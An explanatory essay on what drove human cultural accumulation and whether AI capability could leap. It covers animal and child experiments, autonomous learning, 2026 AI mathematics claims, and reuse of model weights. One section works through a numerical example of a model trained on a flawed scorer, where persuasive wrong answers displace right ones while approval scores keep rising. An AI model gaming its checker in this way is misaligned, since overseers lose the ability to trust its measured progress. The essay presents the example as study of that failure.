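Growth rises with the square of population because a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and that percentage applies to twice as many people. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. This growth is hyperbolic, like the trend in warship sizes that AI Impacts described. It can seem explosive even when neither brains nor teaching has improved.

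Kremer tested the idea on places that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By about 1500, their ranking by technology roughly matched their ranking by starting population, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The match is impressive, but it rests on only five cases. The larger areas also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which may explain some of their lead.

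The start of farming probably needs a third explanation besides better brains and larger populations. People in several parts of the world began farming within a few thousand years of each other, after hundreds of thousands of years without it. Groups that far apart are unlikely to have improved their brains or their teaching at the same time, but they all experienced the warmer, more stable climate that followed the ice age. Farming then supported far more people, who lived closer together and had more neighbours to learn from. The change in climate may therefore have started a process that population growth kept going.

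Writing is the clearest improvement in the retention of knowledge, since a text can outlive everyone who understands it. But farming spread for thousands of years before anyone wrote, so writing can't have started the acceleration that came with farming. Writing also wasn't enough to start industry, which came nearly 5,000 years later.

The growth of science is harder to attribute to either a change in the learning process or raw capacity. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, which began to rise at the start of the scientific revolution. It argues that such counts don't show that technology became more complex. The counts do suggest that people were making discoveries faster, but better instruments, printed books and more scholars could all have contributed.

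The Industrial Revolution is hard to reconcile with Kremer's explanation because it began in Britain, although China had many times as many people. He can reply that Britain drew on ideas from all of Eurasia, but that explains only why industry began somewhere in Eurasia, not why it began in Britain. The usual explanations for that include coal, trade, wages and political institutions. Whatever the right mix, we don't need a change in the brain to explain growth that sped up within a few generations.

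### A jump or a steep curve?

Paige and Perreault's 62 sequences average one every 53,000 years. In the small model of retention, a people just past the threshold doubles its knowledge about every 87 generations, or 1,740 years, so its knowledge would double about 30 times between two such samples. An archaeologist would see almost nothing and then an enormous gain, even if each generation had known only slightly more than the last.

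The starting dates are uncertain on a similar scale. Archaeologists rarely find the first example of anything, so Key estimates statistically how much earlier stone toolmaking began. The estimate is about 3.9 million years ago, nearly 600,000 years before the oldest known tools. That gap is as long as the whole period since tools clearly exceeded the baseline. With errors this large, we often can't tell whether a change in the brain came before or after the tools it might explain.

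Population figures for recent millennia are closer together but not much more reliable. Populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500 are within the range of common estimates. With those figures, population doubled about every 1,800 years in the first period and every 1,300 in the second, so growth sped up. If the population in AD 1 was instead 300 million, the doubling times become about 1,600 and 2,600 years, which means growth slowed down.

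Hanson and Kremer differ over whether long-run growth came in separate modes or followed a smooth curve. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had built an elaborate statistical model of long-run growth doubted that such mathematics gave more insight than verbal argument, because the data are so bad.

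## What do experiments on apes, children and adults show?

Researchers can test how well members of a living species do without anyone to learn from, which prehistoric evidence can't show for early humans. Some experiments give the same problem to learners who can watch somebody solve it and to learners who can't. Others compare two species on problems that involve other individuals and problems that don't.

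### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but hadn't started school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

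On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape only 33% to 36%. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%, and chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward. If people simply have more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too.

This is the best-known evidence that humans differ from other apes mainly in their ability to learn from others. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A toddler who already matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee may be the better learner in general, and might outperform the chimpanzee as an adult. Herrmann and colleagues think adults' other advantages come largely from what their early social skills let them absorb. Testing adults wouldn't show which explanation is right, because every adult has had years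 of both brain growth and teaching.

It is also unclear how well the tests measure physical intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on most of the tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If the tests barely distinguish monkeys from apes, they might also miss a real difference between apes and children.

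A common objection is that these studies compare captive apes with children raised at home. A human ran every test, so in the social tasks the apes had to read the gaze and gestures of another species, while the children read those of their own. Herrmann and colleagues chose sanctuary apes that had grown up in close contact with people and lived in large, semi-natural enclosures. The chimpanzees also matched the children on physical tasks in the same test, so general fear or boredom can't explain their low social scores, though trouble reading humans still could.

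Later work suggests that the gap in social understanding is smaller than it looked. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look in anticipation towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is, even though the chimpanzees know it has gone. The children studied are also an unusual sample. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, research on how children come to use tools has persistently left out children outside Western, industrialised societies.

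The abilities to learn from others and to learn alone may not be separate. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues think that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. This is a small-scale version of the feedback loop in the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues.

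### A box with three stages

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested something closer to accumulation. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals' rewards were carrot, apple and grapes. Children got stickers that became bigger and more attractive at each stage.

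| | Individuals | Hours with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 22 in the first year, 18 in the second | 53 | 2 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 per group | 4 | 1 |
| Children aged 3 and 4 | 35 | 2.5 per group | 4 | 15 |

In other chimpanzee groups, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages, but this didn't help her companions much. The chimpanzees learned the first stage from one another but not the later ones.

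The children treated the box as a joint activity. Dean and colleagues counted 23 clear cases of teaching, all of them spoken, such as "push that button there". Children also copied each other's movements and gave away 215 of the rewards they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had some social support (teaching, copying or gifts). Seven of the eight who didn't solve even the first stage had none.

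Dean and colleagues concluded that imitation, generosity and teaching through speech make cumulative culture possible. They also tested whether chimpanzees failed because others stole their food, because high-ranking animals kept the box to themselves, or because the group ignored low-ranking inventors, but found little support for these explanations.

Receiving a sticker doesn't teach a child how to turn a dial, though, so the link between gifts and success may not be causal. Keen children might attract more gifts and advice and also keep trying for longer. Dean and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the child who gives help is not the child who benefits from it. But children may offer less help to a child who looks bored.

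*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) checked how far children could get with the box alone, using another 35 children of about the same age. Dean and Kendal were both on the team. Each child had one 20-minute session, compared with five half-hour sessions for each of the original groups. Even so, children could reach the last stage without help.

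So the help wasn't necessary, and the experiment no longer shows that social learning took children beyond what they could do alone. It even gives some support to the raw capacity explanation, because a child working alone can do in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees managed in 30 hours, which looks like a difference in individual ability. It's harder to say how much of that difference is in their brains, since a British four-year-old has probably used plenty of buttons and dials.

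Dean and colleagues answer the objection about captivity by saying that long studies of wild chimpanzees and capuchins haven't found clear cases of cumulative culture either. They add that the same captive animals had learned simpler tasks from each other in earlier experiments.

Chimpanzees may also fail to build on what they see because they are content with what they already do. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then saw a quicker one. Few switched while the old method still worked. After the experimenters made it much less efficient, most of those that had a skilled chimpanzee to watch switched to another strategy. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), 167 American children aged three to five faced a similar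 choice, and most who had learned the inefficient method switched to the better one. Dean and colleagues found no sign that chimpanzees were conservative in this way, because theirs kept handling the box after solving the first stage, but animals can evidently be curious about a device and still be slow to give up a habit.

### Chains of learners

Researchers imitate generations in a laboratory by using transmission chains, in which each participant learns from the previous one. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* explains that some chains start with an invented language in which random labels stand for pictures. The first participant tries to memorise the language, and the next learns from whatever the first reproduces, including any mistakes.

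In a well-known version by Caldwell and Millen, adults made paper planes, and the planes flew further as the chain went on. Reindl and colleagues point out that a few people could have reached the final distances alone, as Caldwell and Millen acknowledged. The planes therefore count as cumulative culture for researchers who require only repeated improvement through copying and invention, but not for those who also require a result that nobody could have reached alone.

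By the first definition, many animals may have cumulative culture. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists claims for crows, baboons, pigeons, chimpanzees, macaques, bighorn sheep and moose. The pigeon claim comes from an experiment in which pairs of birds flew home from an unfamiliar place. When the experimenters kept replacing one member of a pair with a newcomer, the pairs found efficient routes sooner than pairs that stayed together.

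*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of participants made planes, baskets and hand-axes. Improvements were more likely to build up when participants could teach or talk, as Lewis and Laland's simulations would lead us to expect. Participants didn't need to understand why a design worked, as long as they copied the successful ones.

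The review also found more accumulation in larger groups and in groups with only partial contact between members. Henrich's formula, from his work on Tasmania, shows why size could matter even in groups this small. Suppose the typical copy falls short of the original by 2*β*, where *β* measures how much copies vary. With one learner per round, the average change per round is −2*β* + 0.58*β*, so the skill declines. With eight learners per round, all copying the best of the previous eight, the average change is −2*β* + 2.66*β*, so the skill improves.

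Adults come to these experiments having already learned a lot, including language and how to handle paper. Young children have learned less, and they don't reliably improve on each other's work. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) had chains of children build towers, and the towers got no taller than what a child could build alone. Children this young readily learn from others, so that ability alone isn't enough to make a tradition improve.

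### Learning what nobody in the group could discover

Some researchers argued that apes can't copy a method they couldn't have invented themselves. On this view, an ape that sees another cracking nuts learns that food is available, then works out the method alone. Two studies published in March 2024 challenge the idea that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't have invented themselves.

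van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and put the ball into a hole. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it. The experimenters then trained one female from each group over eight days. In the following two months, 14 others learned the skill.

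All 14 had watched at least nine successful attempts, and chimpanzees who had seen more tended to learn faster. But watching didn't guarantee success. One female, Rachel, learned after seeing nine and went on to work the machine 926 times, while another, Maggie, saw 289 and never learned. The study doesn't establish what the learners copied. They may have reproduced the whole method, or noticed that the ball and the drawer mattered and worked out the rest.

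Failing for three months also doesn't prove that a skill is out of reach. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an earlier experiment in which some chimpanzees eventually discovered a complete tool-making technique that nobody had shown them. The machine stayed in the enclosures for another eight months before the training, apparently without a single success, though the researchers weren't monitoring it closely. Some skills stay out of reach even with demonstrations. At the same sanctuary, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* tested whether four chimpanzees could learn to make and use sharp stone flakes under six kinds of social learning, and none did.

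The other study, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), used a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar. Three colonies had between 36 and 72 hours with the box, and no bee opened it. Pushing the blue tab gave no reward, and the experimenters could train demonstrators only by hiding some sugar under it at first. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging beside a demonstrator, without getting a reward for the first.

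All five bees that learned the trick had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned it. With so few bees, this could be luck. If the partner's technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall in the squeezing group about 8% of the time. But Bridges and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Squeezing brings the first push closer to the reward, and a bee that follows closely behind also ends up squeezing through, so it can repeat the movement without really imitating anything.

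These results count against the idea that other animals lack only a way to pass on knowledge, and fit Kulveit's argument that animals have plenty of ways to do so. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think social transmission itself is unlikely to be what holds back cumulative culture in other species. In both studies, though, humans supplied the invention. A wild group would have to wait for one of its members to make the discovery, and then for someone to improve on it. Neither experiment tested whether the learners could add a further step.

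Bumblebees also face an extreme form of the reset. In temperate regions a colony usually lasts only one generation, and the young queens that survive it may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Bridges and colleagues note that this would wipe out each year's progress, and they suggest looking for culture in honeybees and tropical species whose colonies last for years. Those species would be a useful test of Pope's explanation. If it is right, a longer-lived colony should hold more complicated traditions even when its members are no cleverer.

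### Why do animal traditions stop improving?

If animals can accumulate knowledge and copy it accurately, something else must set human culture apart. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) raised this problem, and Morgan and Feldman (2024) propose an answer in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They compared human culture with animal culture and with two other ways parents affect offspring without changing their genes: epigenetic inheritance, in which chemical marks that influence gene activity pass to the young, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its offspring. They concluded that changes can build up in all of these systems, but that only human culture can keep building on them indefinitely.

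In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan illustrates the mental ability that may lie behind this with the example of making breakfast for his sons. He has to get out the pots, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these goals has its own smaller steps. Animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences or goals within goals. If so, their traditions would improve only until they reached the most complicated behaviour one animal can hold in mind.

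Some of the examples don't involve learning. A young leafcutter ant queen founds her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, which has become genetically different from wild fungus over millions of years. Those changes have accumulated in the fungus, not in anything ants have learned. Humpback wh
ales' songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex, are a closer parallel to cumulative learning.

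The proposal partly supports the capacity reading. Although better copying could take an animal past its limit in the small model of retention, it wouldn't on Morgan's account, because the limit is in how the animal's brain organises actions. An improvement in brains might have removed that limit for our ancestors.

The evidence for a limit of this kind is mixed. The bees that succeeded had seen two steps merged into one, and chimpanzees learned only the first stage of Dean's box from each other. But the chimpanzees in Zambia learned a sequence that began with fetching a ball, so they can manage more than one step. One could test for a limit directly by training demonstrators on longer and longer sequences and checking whether observers fail at about the same length however many demonstrations they see. If they did, copying more faithfully would help them little.

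A laboratory chain is unlikely to show whether a tradition will keep improving. In the small model, retaining 96% of knowledge instead of 95% eventually makes an enormous difference. But after ten generations, equivalent to a chain of ten participants, a population that retains 95% inherits about 9.4*L* and one that retains 96% inherits about 10*L*, where *L* is what one generation discovers unaided. Ordinary variation between participants would easily hide a difference of 6%.

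## Is passing on knowledge enough without a way to judge it?

In the experiments on chimpanzees and bumblebees, people chose a technique and trained an animal to demonstrate it. Without that help, the animals would also have had to recognise a good technique when one of them discovered it. Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation of the rise of humans leaves out this step.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says that lasting progress requires a process that generates ideas and passes them on, selects the ones that work, and keeps building on those without limit. Evolution does all three with genes, and science does them with ideas.

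Byrnes reads Pope as explaining only the first ingredient. On that reading, people pass on far more information than other animals do, and language models already do the same, so we shouldn't expect a second leap of the same kind from AI. Byrnes agrees that a model trained on human writing can keep up with human knowledge, and even add a little to it if a person picks out the good ideas. Without that person, he expects nonsense to spread, and he points to the misleading AI-generated images in search results. But he thinks an AI with all three ingredients could go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt's, or further.

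Pope could answer that his account assumes brains can already select useful behaviour. They did this long before culture, and an animal that fails to crack a nut soon tries something else. That works when results come quickly, but not when a bad way of preparing food takes years to cause harm.

### Judging without new evidence

Byrnes divides selection into two kinds. The first is judging an idea by new evidence, such as an experiment or a company's bankruptcy. The second, which he calls discernment, is judging whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what we already know. Evolution uses only the first kind. To show what discernment can do alone, he imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They get no new data, but they come out with more and better mathematics. People built modern mathematics in much this way, long before computers could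 check proofs.

Discernment can also improve with practice, even if nobody checks the answers. Byrnes mentions Alexander Grothendieck, who felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, but later rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. If good judgement can make up for slow thinking to that extent, we could badly underestimate what a learner will achieve by measuring how fast it learns.

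Byrnes himself raises the objection that fields where evidence is scarce, such as moral philosophy and economics, seem to make little progress. He thinks this is partly true but much too strong. Mathematics is a convenient example for him, though, because another person can check a proof step by step, so a group of economists might gain less from a month in a locked building.

Pope suggested that AI might take off quickly if it began gathering its own data, for instance by running fast cycles of biology experiments. Byrnes objects to treating new data as the bottleneck. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and he says that in his own field, neuroscience, the data needed to settle a question is often already in papers that nobody has analysed well. If he is right, we can't measure how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting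 its experiments.

### Learning from one's own best attempts

Pope did discuss selection elsewhere. Byrnes quotes him as saying that autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving through its own work without new human-made training data, needs a generator-discriminator gap. This means that the system is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Most people have such a gap with sudoku, since it is much easier to check a finished grid than to fill one in. A system with a gap can repeat four steps:

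1. Produce many answers to each problem.
2. Score them.
3. Train on the answers with the best scores.
4. Start again with the improved model.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 78% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but persuasive. A scorer approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones, and all of the persuasive wrong ones. After training, the model gives each kind of answer in the same proportion as among the approved answers.

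| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Answers the scorer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 28% |
| 1 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 68% |
| 2 | 85% | 4% | 11% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | under 1% | 12% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 97% |

In the first round, out of every 100 answers, the scorer approves 18 right ones, about 8 plainly wrong ones and 2 that are persuasive but wrong, so 65% of the approved answers are right. The model improves quickly until the plainly wrong answers have almost gone. From then on, persuasive wrong answers replace right ones because the scorer rates them slightly higher. The approval rate keeps rising, so anyone looking only at the scores would think the model was still improving.

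Training achieves nothing if the scorer approves right and wrong answers equally often. Approving right answers more often is enough to start improving, and if the scorer never approved a wrong answer, every answer would be right after one round. But for improvement to continue, the scorer has to keep telling right answers from wrong ones as the generator gets better at producing answers it approves. Byrnes thinks Pope overlooks this, and that people can keep improving because their discernment improves too.

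### Where a program can mark the work

The rules of a board game determine the result without error. AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with the rules and random moves. At each turn, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search looked ahead from the most promising moves. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind trained the network to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict who won, which improved the next search. The company reported in 2017 that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, though it used thousands of specialised chips.

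The rules decide who has won, so AlphaZero could raise its score only by getting better at the game. It also played against itself, so its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did and its games were never hopeless or trivial.

Reinforcement learning can work in a similar way for language models when a program marks their attempts. For a mathematics question with a known answer, the program checks the model's answer against it. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. For a formal proof, it can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

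Wrong work passes some of these checks more easily than others. Bad reasoning can produce the right number, and code can pass every test but fail on a case the tests don't cover. Lean rejects false steps, but it can't check whether the statement is the one people meant to prove.

Even a perfect check is useless if the model never succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance is only 6%, and it will usually have nothing to learn from. Someone therefore has to keep finding problems that are just within the model's reach, whereas AlphaZero's opponent provided them automatically.

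### What AI proved in 2026

As far as Byrnes knew when he wrote his review, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes a claim to the contrary that was soon shown to be false. OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published.

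Better evidence came in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In September, the research group Epoch AI published a controlled test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were important, difficult and still unsolved in August. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. Only a proof or disproof that passed a Lean checker counted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

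Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All these attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra disproved one problem in all six of its attempts, but it made 172 attempts on other problems without solving any of them, so the checker had no successes to reward on those problems.

By 29 October, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which had released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems on 6 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. OpenAI therefore did at least some of the selecting.

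About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI mathematical work came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the release to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about those without a Lean version.

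If Sutherland is right, the model can often judge an argument without a proof assistant, which Byrnes had said the AI systems of his time definitely couldn't do. The dates of two later results also suggest that models can do this. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced major proofs on 16 and 18 October and that each had a Lean version a day later. If Lean played no part before that, the models found complete arguments without it. They might still have developed this judgement by training on problems that a program could check.

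A Lean proof can leave doubt about the written proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the proof private while a committee of physicists considered it, so nobody else could check it.

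In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined formulas are hard to compute. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, although no full review by mathematicians was on record. Passing the checkers makes a wrong step very unlikely. People would still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof.

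### Building on results that may be wrong

These proofs provide less evidence about the third ingredient, building on earlier work. Root.cz reports that several of the new results share a framework from the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). A model that develops a tool for one problem and uses it on the next is accumulating knowledge in Byrnes's sense, as long as it keeps the tool. In 2025, Byrnes thought existing models did too little of this. A scientific community corrects its textbooks for the next generation, but a released model had no comparable way to correct its permanent knowledge.

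The October release shows how errors can accumulate along with knowledge. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a single sign error, which ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

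Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but small error rates compound when results depend on one another. If each result has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, then a result that relies on 20 earlier ones has only a 36% chance that all 20 are right. At 99.9% each, the chance is 98%. Long chains of work therefore need much stricter selection than single results do, and Lean can provide it if someone can put in the work of translating the proofs. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, while Epoch AI notes that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of the extra work went into proving a known result that Lean's library didn't yet include.

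### Where there is no checker

There is much less evidence about fields where no program can grade the work. Byrnes believes that OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, on problems with known answers, hoping it would also get better at other problems. It did improve on new problems in science and mathematics. But he had heard that such models got no better at poetry, and perhaps slightly worse, though he doesn't vouch for this.

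Lean also can't judge some parts of mathematics, including whether a reader can follow a proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a colleague tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and another who thought the ones he had looked at were better at citing other people's work.

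Lean can't show whether a result is important either. In November, OpenAI published a long paper on the fastest possible way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that its argument also seemed to prove that a simpler task, checking a list for duplicates, requires a number of logic gates that grows faster than the length of the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that researchers had made almost no progress on bounds of this kind since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result, which still needed independent checking.

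This looks like Byrnes's picture of an AI that generates ideas while people pick out the valuable ones. But the paper's abstract mentioned the bound, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), so the model had given it some prominence. The model might have ranked the bound highly if asked. A better test would be to ask a model to predict which of its results experts will still be using in a few years, and compare its predictions with those of mathematicians.

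### Would better judgement cause a sudden gain?

Some commenters on Pope's argument think better judgement would bring a leap in capability because a learner who could use recorded knowledge properly would have so much of it to draw on. This knowledge would be an overhang, a stock of unused resources that one change could suddenly put to use. One commenter imagined copying a 12-year-old's mind into a computer and giving it a thousand years to read the internet. He doubted that it would produce much, but thought there was some chance that a 19-year-old in the same position would produce something extremely useful. On this view, a slightly better learner also chooses better things to read and connects them better, so a small early advantage keeps growing.

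Another commenter expected a leap in AI capability to come from a better learning architecture. Early humans had to build up their culture before their brains could achieve much, but an AI with the right design could read thousands of years of it from the start. Its capabilities could therefore rise much more sharply than ours did. An opponent saw the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain and, like Pope, credited the human leap to culture. He argued that language models can't repeat that leap because they already have access to accumulated knowledge.

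Both sides agree that models have read a great deal, but they disagree about how much of its value is still unused. Some of the 2026 mathematics suggests that a fair amount is. According to experts quoted by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results that OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This suggests that published ideas can contain answers that nobody has yet put together. Developers may gradually use up this remaining value, though, if they have each model select or write training data for the next.

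The main reply to Byrnes is that autonomous learning need not arrive more abruptly than any other advance. Developers already have inefficient versions of it, and they will use it more when it improves models more cheaply than training on human writing does. Suppose the same improvement now costs 100 times as much through autonomous learning, and that this cost halves every year. The two methods would cost the same after about six and a half years, and developers would gain almost nothing on the day they switched. A leap would need a sudden large improvement in the algorithm, and that would cause a leap in any kind of training.

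One defence of Byrnes's view compares two ways to spend a week looking for a good experiment. In the first, you have to read randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word. In the second, you can follow whatever looks promising, stop to think and reread the hard parts. Almost anyone would learn far more in the second week. The person defending gradual progress accepted this about people but pointed out that nobody yet has an AI that learns so efficiently. The comparison shows how much developers could gain from better autonomous learning, but not whether they would gain it all at once.

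The argument from cost also assumes that developers can keep training on human writing until something better is ready. If they run out of useful text first, even inefficient autonomous learning could restart stalled progress.

Judgement may also have a threshold. Suppose the scorer in the earlier example approves 80% of persuasive wrong answers instead of all of them. After 30 rounds, the model gets more than 99% of its answers right instead of 30%, because the scorer now approves right answers slightly more often than persuasive wrong ones. After three rounds, the two models are still close, at 93% and 88%, so a developer who tested them then could easily miss that one was about to get worse.

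## How much of what AI models learn is kept for later models?

Developers often start a new model from random weights, so what the old model learned is lost unless someone passes it on in another form. This looks like the loss between generations that Pope blames for the slow progress of other animals. If the loss is as large in AI, then AI also has an overhang of untapped capability, which a better way of passing on learning could release suddenly. Pope says AI has no such overhang.

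### What one model leaves to the next

Developers keep nearly everything that went into a model. They keep the training text and usually add to it. Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments), the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. Developers also keep their code, the settings that worked, and the tasks and automatic checks they built for reinforcement learning.

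Some of what the model itself learned can pass to a newer model through distillation, in which the newer model trains on the older one's answers. Kulveit finds this indirect, because the older model has to turn its knowledge into a large amount of text and the newer one has to rebuild the knowledge from that text. Human teachers also have to put what they know into words, but a model can produce as much teaching material as its owner will pay for. Distillation doesn't pass on knowledge that nobody thinks to ask the older model about.

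Developers sometimes reuse a model's weights directly too. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training a large language model from scratch costs so much that people typically fine-tune an existing one, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts with nearly everything the earlier model had learned. Developers usually can't reuse weights this way if they change the size or design of the network, because the old weights no longer fit.

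AI developers keep far more of what each generation learns than animals do. They mostly lose the work of turning data into skill, which they have to repeat, and whatever a model learned after its release.

### Would reusing old models help much?

Pope's argument concerns the first loss. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he says each leading model uses "geometrically more compute" than the one before, so even perfect reuse of the earlier compute would add little. He doesn't give a growth rate, but suppose each model uses five times as much as its predecessor. If the newest used 1 unit, the one before it used 1/5, the one before that 1/25, and so on. All the earlier models together used

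1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

Perfect reuse would therefore be like giving the newest model 25% more compute. If capability rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by five, 25% more compute is worth about 14% of one generation's progress, or two and a half months if generations are 18 months apart. This would be a one-time gain. Every later model would be 25% ahead of where it would have been, but the rate of growth would stay the same.

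For any growth factor *r*, the earlier models together used 1/(*r* − 1) times as much as the newest.

| Growth in compute per generation | Earlier models' compute compared with the newest | Value of perfect reuse, in generations of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 0.05 |
| 5 times | 25% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 100% | 1 |
| 1.2 times | 500% | about 10 |

The Llama figures fit this pattern. The first two versions together read 3.4 trillion tokens, or 23% as many as the third.

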